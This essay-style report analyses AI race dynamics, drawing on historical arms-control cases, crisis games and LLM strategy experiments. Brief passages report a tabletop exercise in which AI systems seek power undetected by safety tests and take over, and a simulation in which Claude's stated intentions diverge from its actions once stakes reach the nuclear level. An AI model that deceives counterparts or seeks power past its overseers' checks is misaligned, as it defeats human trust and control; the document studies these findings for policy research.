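A January 2023 draft of the convention applied to both public and private actors. According to press reports at the time, the United States wanted to limit the obligations to public bodies, while the EU wanted to include companies. The final text requires governments to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the same obligations or choose "other appropriate measures".

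The convention excludes national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research on systems not yet released, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. It also provides for each government to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but does not impose one.

The final text is weaker on private companies than the early draft, probably in part because the United States took part in the negotiations. A single important player that wanted weaker obligations could have narrowed what Tsebelis calls the win set as much as dozens of players with similar aims, so the number of governments was not necessarily the cause. The European governments could have written stricter rules without the United States, but those rules would not have bound the country with most of the leading AI companies.

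A pause on frontier training would have to cover much of what the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out, including unreleased models and national security work. The negotiations would also need to include China, which took no part in the talks on the convention.

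## Historical cases of misjudged rivals and negotiated inspection

Governments have often misjudged a rival when deciding whether to race, bargain or admit inspectors. The archives on several of these cases are now open, so historians can compare what each side believed with what was true. None of the cases involved AI, and most concerned weapons that an outsider could, in principle, count.

### The race against a German bomb

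German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and America feared that Hitler would have an atomic bomb first. The Allies knew little about German work, so they planned as if Germany might be ahead. But the German army had decided by 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. German physicists, in turn, underestimated the Allies. Several of them, interned in England in August 1945, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because they thought their own work was more advanced.

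In November 1944, an American intelligence mission corrected the Allies' overestimate of the German bomb program when it captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other justifications, including the war with Japan. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly present this remark as a message to President Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier.

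They also use the Manhattan Project to show how decisiveness, the value of a small lead, can rise as a technology develops. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose to 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and scientists became more secretive and, according to this account, less careful. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which gave it a reason to hurry besides greater confidence in the technology.

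### Sputnik and the missile gap

In the 1950s, the United States struggled to learn about Soviet rockets. According to David (2020), US intelligence missed nearly all the main Soviet advances of the period. One of them was Sputnik, the first satellite, launched on 4 October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American officials had underestimated Soviet progress and that President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December.

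Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets were more powerful than many Americans had thought, but it also led many to conclude wrongly that the Soviet Union would soon have a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The rocket that launched Sputnik, the SS-6, made a poor weapon because it could not stay fueled for long and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. The Soviet Union deployed very few SS-6s as weapons but kept using the rocket for space flights.

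Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Premier Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. An internal history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, shows that agency analysts accepted this claim as fact a few months later. The table compares the forecasts in an American intelligence estimate of February 1960 with a later count of Soviet ICBM launchers.

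| Date | Later count | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Analysts could see that the Soviet Union was testing missiles but could not find where it was deploying them. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force thought American spy planes had missed the others. CIA analysts were puzzled because they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been hard to hide.

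Bird and Bird note that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy gave the lowest and most accurate forecasts, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy may also be partly due to self-interest.

To disprove the missile gap, American intelligence had to show that missiles were absent across a vast country. In August 1960, the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. As the satellites covered more ground, many suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or barely begun. In September 1961, an expert panel concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launch pads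 ready for use.

The table's figure of four Soviet missiles comes from later analysis. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it with about 40 American missiles in 1961, so there was a gap, but it favoured the United States. The comparison leaves out bombers, submarine missiles and the shorter-range Soviet missiles that could reach Western Europe.

Intelligence gathering also interfered with diplomacy. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly to protect the chances of an arms agreement, then resumed them under pressure at home. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, ending hopes of progress there on a nuclear test ban.

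Khrushchev gained little from the bluff. He had demanded a new settlement for Berlin within six months, but the NATO allies stood together and he let the deadline pass. In October 1961, a senior American official publicly described the strength of the American arsenal, which showed that Washington no longer believed the boasts. Khrushchev now knew that his rival knew how small his force was. The accurate information that reassured Washington may have made Moscow feel less secure, and historians often include a wish to repair the imbalance among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

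### Whether the truth slowed the American build-up

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that better photography allowed policymakers to "shift gears". Bird and Bird similarly claim that the new estimate gave officials a basis for rationalising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. But the arsenal kept growing. McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) listed 1,000 launchers for Minuteman, the main American ICBM, and 656 for submarine missiles. The United States had therefore built about 25 times as many land-based missiles as it had when it learned that it was ahead.

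Defence Secretary Robert McNamara explained that planners had to prepare for the "worst plausible case" and be able to retaliate even after a surprise attack. By his figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A planner who prepares for the worst case will respond only weakly to good news about a rival's current forces, because the rival could still build more later. McNamara conceded in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately.

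The new information may still have had some effect. Air Force leaders had wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, and it was easier to refuse them once estimates no longer showed a missile gap. The size of this effect is unknown because no one knows how large the build-up would have been if the false estimates had stood. The evidence is more consistent with the new information limiting the build-up than reversing it.

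Later American estimates were too low. A mid-1960s *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers by fiscal year 1968, more than the official estimate of 514 to 582. By September 1968, American officials counted about 900. Satellites could photograph silos under construction but could not show how many the Soviet government intended to build.

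People who wanted more weapons also used ambiguous evidence to argue for them. In the 1960s, American intelligence could not tell whether a new Soviet defence system called Tallinn was meant to shoot down aircraft or missiles. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American military chiefs cited Tallinn as a reason to build an American missile defence. More information eventually showed that Tallinn was weak and did not threaten America's ability to retaliate.

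### Reading Japan's instructions in Washington

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, one side knew far more than the other, and the talks succeeded. In November 1921, the United States proposed that the leading naval powers stop building battleships for ten years and scrap many of their existing ones. Japan would keep 6 tons of large warships for every 10 that the United States and Britain each kept, but the Japanese delegation demanded 7.

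American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They could fall back to 6.5. As a last resort they could accept 6, provided the powers did not strengthen their bases in the Pacific. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held out for 6. Japan accepted in December in return for limits on Pacific fortifications, and also kept a new battleship that the original proposal would have scrapped.

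The outcome fits Fearon's bargaining model. In the earlier example, state A asked for too much because it did not know whether B would lose 0.05 or 0.25 in a race. If A could read B's instructions, it would demand 0.75 when B's loss was 0.05 and 0.95 when it was 0.25. B would accept either demand, so there would be no race, and A's average share would be 0.85. One-sided information can therefore make an agreement more likely while giving most of the gain to the side that has it.

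The cables may have made only a modest difference in Washington. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, while a ratio of 10 to 7 would have given Japan 367,500. The 52,500-ton difference equaled one and a half battleships of the maximum size. Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, already thought his country could not afford a race with the United States, so Hughes might have won the same ratio without the cables.

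Both sides could also count the existing ships. The cables revealed how little Japan would settle for, which satellites and inspectors would not have shown. This advantage depended on secrecy, because Tokyo would have changed its codes had it known. When Yardley published the story in 1931, it angered people in Japan, where many naval officers already resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Its growing militarism probably mattered more than the codebreaking, but a government that learns it bargained at such a disadvantage may trust the next negotiation less.

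### Seven inspections or three

In 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but small underground tests looked like earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year, but Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying.

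The two sides' numbers moved as follows:

- The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year in 1960, for 12 to 20 in 1961, for 8 to 10 at the end of 1962 and for 7 in February 1963.
- The Soviet Union offered 3 in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961 and returned to 2 or 3 in December 1962.

American seismologists found that they had overestimated how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. This was one reason Washington lowered its demand for inspections, which narrowed the dispute.

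The final Soviet offer seems to have rested partly on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered mentioning eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and that the Americans had then made him look foolish. By his account, he had made a difficult concession to close the deal, but the Americans saw it only as an opening bid. The letters corrected the mistake about numbers but left Khrushchev with more reason to distrust Washington.

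To roughly estimate how much the extra inspections would have helped, suppose that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 20% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have had a 42% chance. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors first, so both chances would probably have been higher. But inspectors would also have needed to find evidence at the site, and the two governments had not agreed on how large an area a team could search.

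Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and critics there already considered seven inspections too few, which limited how far he could move towards three. But in May 1963, 34 senators sponsored a resolution in favour of a ban that would leave out underground tests. Khrushchev accepted the idea in July, and in August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could monitor compliance from outside the others' territory, so they no longer had to settle the dispute over inspectors. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

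The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the development of weapons. The United States conducted about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. Disagreement over the number of inspections may not have been the only obstacle to a full ban, since weapons designers in both countries wanted to keep testing. The narrower terms also don't fully explain the treaty's success, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders more willing to reach an agreement.

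States later signed a complete test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force. As Baker describes, a network of 300 sensor stations now monitors for tests, and the treaty would allow inspectors to visit suspicious sites. An equivalent narrow treaty on AI might limit only training runs that outsiders could detect by their size, and developers might respond by moving to work it didn't cover.

### SALT and the American figures

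In June 1967, McNamara tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make the arms race worse. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused by the lecture. The two governments still disagreed about the danger of the technology as well as about each other's strength. In 1972, they signed a treaty strictly limiting missile defences as part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

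The Soviet delegation gave almost no figures for its own forces, so the negotiators used American ones. According to a well-known account, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation. A diplomat may therefore know less about their own country's programme than the rival's negotiators do. In AI talks, such a diplomat could unknowingly give a false answer about a laboratory's progress.

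An accompanying interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers without specifying it. The United States counted 1,054 of its own and 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. The agreement let each side check compliance by satellite and banned deliberate concealment that would impede these checks. The parties did not need to exchange secret records because each could observe the other's silos.

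Reliance on satellites also affected what the agreement limited. A photograph could show a launcher but not how many warheads were inside the missile. SALT froze the number of launchers but not warheads, and both sides went on to fit missiles with several warheads each. A limit on chips would similarly leave both sides free to improve their algorithms.

The Senate objected to the published totals and asked that future agreements not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. American bombers and a lead in warheads made up for the difference in launchers, but the unequal totals were easy to attack. During the next round of talks, which led to a treaty in 1979, the Soviet Union accepted an agreed set of figures for both sides. The chief Soviet negotiator reportedly said that this overturned four hundred years of Russian history.

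Inspections came later still, and Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. In his review, each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. This supports starting with a limited AI agreement, although moving from SALT to inspections of long-range missiles took about two decades.

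### Iraq, where inspections changed few minds

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and found no serious violation, but they did not know about a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. Baker notes that Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite these inspections, and that the shock led governments to strengthen the inspection system considerably.

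After the war, the danger was that others would overestimate Iraq's weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present, and kept no records that could prove it. It also hid its past biological weapons programme until 1995, when it admitted more after a senior official defected. Inspectors had therefore caught Iraq lying about weapons that mostly no longer existed. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes.

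In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November. The United Nations team for chemical and biological weapons and missiles carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no hidden stockpile. Nuclear inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had had no significant stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

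The inspectors' failure to find anything did little to change beliefs in Washington, partly because officials expected Iraq to hide its weapons well. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had a 20% chance of finding them if they existed. After an empty search, the official should still be 88% sure. If the chance of finding them was 80%, the official's confidence should fall to 64%. The failure before 1991 encouraged officials to assume a chance closer to 20%. So did Iraq's record of lying and obstruction, which Coe and Vaynman attribute, for the period after 1991, to fear for the regime's survival.

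Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for openness. In 1997, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In 1998, Congress made it American policy to support removing Saddam Hussein from power. The American government had used the inspections to gather its own intelligence, which made Iraqi complaints about spying harder to dismiss.

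Some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam for reasons that a clean inspection would not have changed, so a false belief alone cannot explain the war. Other governments, including France and Germany, saw the same reports as a reason to give inspectors more time. The reports could persuade people who had not already decided what it would mean if inspectors found nothing.

### Four races in one table

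Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with four historical cases. They sort the cases by how far the laggard trailed a capable leader and by whether information about that gap was public, then judge how much risk the laggard took.

| Case | Gap | Information | Laggard's risk | Main problem with the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM race | large | private | high | The United States was ahead but thought it was behind |
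| Space race | small | public | high | The rush created little danger to the world |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | large | public | low | Many members had other reasons not to build a bomb |
| South Africa's nuclear programme | small | private | low | South Africa was far behind the nuclear powers |

The ICBM race shows that a state that thinks it is losing may speed up. However, a state in the model knows the true range of its rival's possible capabilities and hears no boasts, whereas American officials were responding to false claims and biased forecasts. The outcome also fits the model poorly, because the United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead and kept building.

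Much of the evidence concerns speed and the number of weapons, whereas the model is about safety. Building 1,000 missiles may increase the danger of war, but it differs from cutting tests to finish a new technology first. Sputnik certainly made the United States hurry, and the failed launch in December 1957 may have been one result. But that rocket fell back onto its launch pad, while a disaster in the model harms every country.

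Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states which know they are far behind tend to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing, and they name Argentina and Brazil as capable countries that held back. But Argentina joined only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and both had earlier run enrichment programmes outside international inspection, partly because they distrusted each other. They eased this rivalry by visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. Their history is stronger evidence that inspection can reassure neighbours than that being far behind the superpowers kept the two countries from racing.

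South Africa assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. All six were fission weapons, though Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear. They argue that secrecy avoided a race, because neither rivals nor the superpowers knew how far the programme had got. But the secrecy was incomplete. A Soviet satellite spotted preparations at a test site in 1977, and both superpowers pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa also had no nearby rival close to building a bomb, so there may have been no race for secrecy to prevent.

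The table has only one example for each combination, so it can show what the model's categories might look like in practice but cannot test the model's predictions. A proper test would need many races, and researchers would have to judge the gap and the available information in each race before looking at how much risk the states took.

### What carries over to AI

The cases fairly consistently support the idea that fear of being behind makes a state speed up, whether or not the fear is justified. They give much less support to the idea that learning the truth makes it slow down again. In both the Manhattan Project and the American missile programme, the correction came after the government had committed money and found other reasons to continue. If this pattern holds for AI, correcting an exaggerated estimate early, before it is used to justify new data centres, would be more useful than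 disproving it later.

The agreements of 1922, 1963 and 1972 all covered things the parties could monitor without sending inspectors into each other's territory, and left out weapons or activities that would have been harder to check. None required complete trust or a full exchange of information, but governments may have signed them partly because the treaties left so much out.

These cases are a poor sample because they are the well-known ones. The missile gap attracts historians because the error was so large, whereas a correct estimate that prevented a race would have drawn much less attention. Cases in which both sides successfully hid their programmes may be missing altogether, and so are negotiations that governments never began because they expected them to fail. The cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. They also overlap, since some of the same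 leaders dealt with the missile gap, Cuba and the test ban.

AI differs from missiles most clearly in being harder to count. Satellites settled the question of the missile gap because they could show that a field had no silo and therefore no missile. They can also find a large data centre under construction, but an unchanged building might contain a much stronger model than it did a month earlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that existing assessments of AI capability are also imprecise and often wrong.

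Another problem is that AI capabilities could change faster than missile forces did. The missile gap lasted about four years, from the first Soviet ICBM test to the estimate of September 1961. In Gan's illustrative scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, a state would have 256 times as much after four years. If a mistaken estimate of a rival's AI took that long to correct, the rival would have changed greatly in the meantime. The SALT figures also stayed useful for years because silos took a long time to build, whereas an estimate of a rival's best model could be out of date within months.

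Private companies also hold much of the information that governments would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force of the 1950s had similar incentives, but it answered to the president, who could order it to share its list of suspected missile sites. A government might have to pass a law before it could demand similar records from a company.

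Governments can assess a rival's AI more easily, in one respect, than they could assess a rival's missiles in the 1950s. Companies publish research and sell access to many of their models, so a rival can test those models directly, whereas Americans could not buy Soviet missiles to test. Public releases can show a minimum level of a country's capability, but the country may have more capable systems that it has not released.

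## Games and simulations of rivals who are unsure of each other

Researchers can vary what players in a crisis game know about their rival and keep everything else the same, but few have done this for AI. Most games so far had no comparison group, and in some of the newest experiments the players are AI models.

### A crisis with an unknown rival

The crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability* come closest to a controlled test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the two games in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. All the players made decisions for the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State.

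The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for one intelligence estimate. One group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence agencies and government, and that the two sides were level. The other group knew that Purple State used AI but not how much. Purple State followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did.

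In the first round, each player picked three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24, including diplomatic, economic and military options of varying severity. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds or severity of responses they chose. In the second round, Purple State fired missiles at the ally's bases. The groups again did not differ significantly in which part of Purple State's military network they wanted to hit or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

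The two groups' responses diverged in the third round, after Purple State launched widespread conventional strikes on both countries. The informed group chose limited strikes in return. The uninformed group hit back significantly harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that a strong blow would make up for what it did not know. The two groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. CSIS concludes that ignorance of a rival's AI makes escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are fighting.

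### What the null result can show

With 29 players, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. If 30% of the informed group would choose a severe response, then by a rough calculation about 80% of the uninformed group would have to do the same for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

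The first-round choices suggest a smaller effect. The informed group chose the mildest options 10 times and the uninformed group 4 times. The uninformed group favored options at the third of six severity levels, choosing them 23 times to the informed group's 14. CSIS thinks these players were probing their rival to learn what it could do. If so, uncertainty changed their tactics without making them more aggressive on average.

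The small sample also weakens the positive result from the third round. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of knowing the balance from the effect of the balance being equal, because the informed players knew that the sides were level. No player learned that Green State was ahead or behind, or received a false estimate. CSIS suggests that future games vary the rival's level of AI and include more players from outside the United States.

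The year also matters because in early 2023 the players mostly discussed AI as a tool for analysing intelligence and speeding up military decisions, and they expected human leaders to remain in charge. Officials who thought AI might soon decide the rivalry could react more strongly to not knowing how capable a rival's AI was.

The games also involved no negotiation over AI. Because Purple State always escalated, better information could not have led to a settlement. Still, the uninformed players said they wanted both sides to understand each other's AI capabilities, and they expected this to make the crisis more stable. This suggests experienced officials might welcome an information exchange, but it does not show that one would work.

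### Races, theft and deception in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams race to develop AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team decides how to spend its research effort and can take two policy actions, without knowing the others' choices. Teams can also keep their choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens.

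*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so.

Espionage was widespread, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. If a theft closes the gap between two teams and the victim does not notice, the victim will still believe it is ahead, while the thief knows it has caught up. The facilitators also found that teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so a government that expected to be the only winner would often have been wrong.

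The players in the races tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This is the preventive war that Fearon's commitment problem predicts, though the players may have been familiar with that argument before they played.

Cooperation was difficult and usually came about only after governments had taken control of their companies or formed partnerships with them. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Companies often told governments that they put safety first while giving it low priority internally.

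Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to believe that this coordination often depended on an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In the race models, such a guarantee would reduce enmity because each side would have less to fear from the other's victory.

These findings are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They also judged how safe a team's advanced AI was, so the disasters partly reflect their views of the danger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The game is mainly a teaching tool, and the study does not compare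 teams given different information about their rivals.

### Whether beliefs changed choices in RAND's exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The participants act as senior American officials who have to advise the president on how to respond.

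*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one exercise. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically credible.

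Participants' recommendations depended on their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

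This is some evidence that beliefs affect willingness to bargain, but the participants held those beliefs before the exercise. A hawkish official may be inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour aggressive policies, without either causing the other. Every participant also received the same report about China, so the exercise can't show what they would have recommended if the report had put China two years behind, or if inspectors had confirmed it.

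Predd and colleagues also found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. In real talks, a government that saw such an advantage might not wait for inspectors to check a claim about its rival.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour game sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players, including former federal officials, faced a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and later turned to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. If something similar happened during a pause, a government might detect an attack on its data centres but spend much of the time it had to respond arguing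 about whether the rival was behind it.

RAND's newer game, Breakwater, is more directly about misperception. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a way to examine when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival's progress, and how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI development affect the risks that players will take. RAND presents the lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they do not yet establish that a change in players' beliefs changes what they do.

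### A pause led by Washington or by Beijing

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, also runs tabletop exercises. A player in two of them has published an account in which the result depended heavily on which government wanted to pause. The account is an anecdote about one play of each version, and the player did not disclose their role.

In the version based on Plan A, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It proposed an international pause, China accepted, and the human players easily kept control of AI. In the other version, China was the worried and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, but it could not get the United States to pause, and the AI systems easily took over.

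The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. Without a deal, it could expect to win the race if it was willing to accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. But when China asked for a pause, it had little to offer in return and could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support the proposal.

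In this account, neither result depended on a mistake about who was ahead. The American team in the second version could have known the exact capability gap and still refused. Evidence about the danger might have changed its mind, but the American companies' safety tests had missed the problem. The tests checked for flagrant misbehaviour, and the AI was seeking power in ways they did not cover.

Other explanations are possible. The second scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build support, and some of those involved thought that China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. The organisers also decided in advance which government would take the danger seriously, so the exercises provide no evidence of how likely either government is to do so.

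### Two agents or three

Language models can play the same game hundreds of times at little cost. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a repeated security dilemma, in which each side may attack because it fears the other will.

On each turn, the agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent were attacking while the other did nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. The game ended after any attack or after ten turns, though the agents did not normally know about the ten-turn limit.

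Chupilkin changed one feature at a time. One version had three agents, another told the agents there would be exactly ten turns, and another let them send each other public messages. Each of the four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began on the first turn | Wars with only one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 52 of 80 | 51 | 25 |
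| Three agents | 65 of 80 | 59 | 14 |
| Two agents, known length | 80 of 80 | 60 | 28 |
| Two agents, public messages | 34 of 80 | 33 | 27 |

Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81.3%. If the games are treated as independent, the margin of error puts the increase between about 3 and 30 percentage points. Part of the increase comes from having one more player who might attack, but individual agents also attacked more often. Based on the figures in the table and the number of attackers in each three-agent war, 49% of agents attacked in the two-agent games and 62% in the three-agent games.

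This fits the idea that more veto players make a settlement harder to keep, since any one agent could end the peace. It does not test whether a third state makes a pause harder to negotiate, because the agents had no terms to agree on. The agents were also equally strong, knew the payoffs, and were unsure only of what the others would do.

Public messages reduced the share of wars to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity, and some agents did use messages to propose rules, such as announcing an attack one turn in advance. But agents could read a message only on the turn after it was sent. Wars on the first turn fell from 51 to 33, and each version had only one later war, so the whole reduction came before any agent had read a message. Knowing they could talk later seems to have made the agents more peaceful at the start. The experiment gives little evidence that reading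 the messages corrected the agents' beliefs.

When the agents knew the game would last ten turns, every game ended in war, and most wars began immediately. Many agents reasoned backwards from the last turn, as the two states do in Stafford and Trager's model when the leader pays the laggard only in money. A pause with a fixed end date might face the same problem, although two governments would continue to deal with each other after a pause ended, whereas these agents had no further dealings after the tenth turn.

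### Deception in simulated nuclear crises

In the simulated crises in *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action in private. The action did not have to match the announcement, so each model could misjudge what its opponent would do.

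The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which gave its opponents reason to trust it. But Claude usually went further than it had announced once a crisis reached the nuclear level, so an opponent that judged its honesty by its early conduct would have been badly misled.

The models also misread each other's motives. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of exceeding its announcements to poor judgement or poor control, but the study interprets it as a deliberate strategy. In another game, Claude, far ahead on turn 11 of 12, took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

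Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, because it became much more willing to escalate when time was running out. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

The simulation occasionally caused accidental escalation by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the replacement was visible only to that model. During a pause, a laboratory could similarly break a limit by mistake, and its rival might see the breach without knowing it was accidental.

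None of the models made a concession, even though the menu of actions included eight ways to do so. At most, they reduced the violence. Governments do sometimes make concessions, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. A simulation without any concessions is therefore a poor guide to how often rivals could agree on a pause.

### Why model behaviour is weak evidence about governments

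A model has nothing at stake in a simulated war, whereas a real leader might lose office or a country. One model writing a leader's decisions also reproduces little of the disagreement among a government's ministries, generals and legislators, although that may matter less when a small circle makes the real decision.

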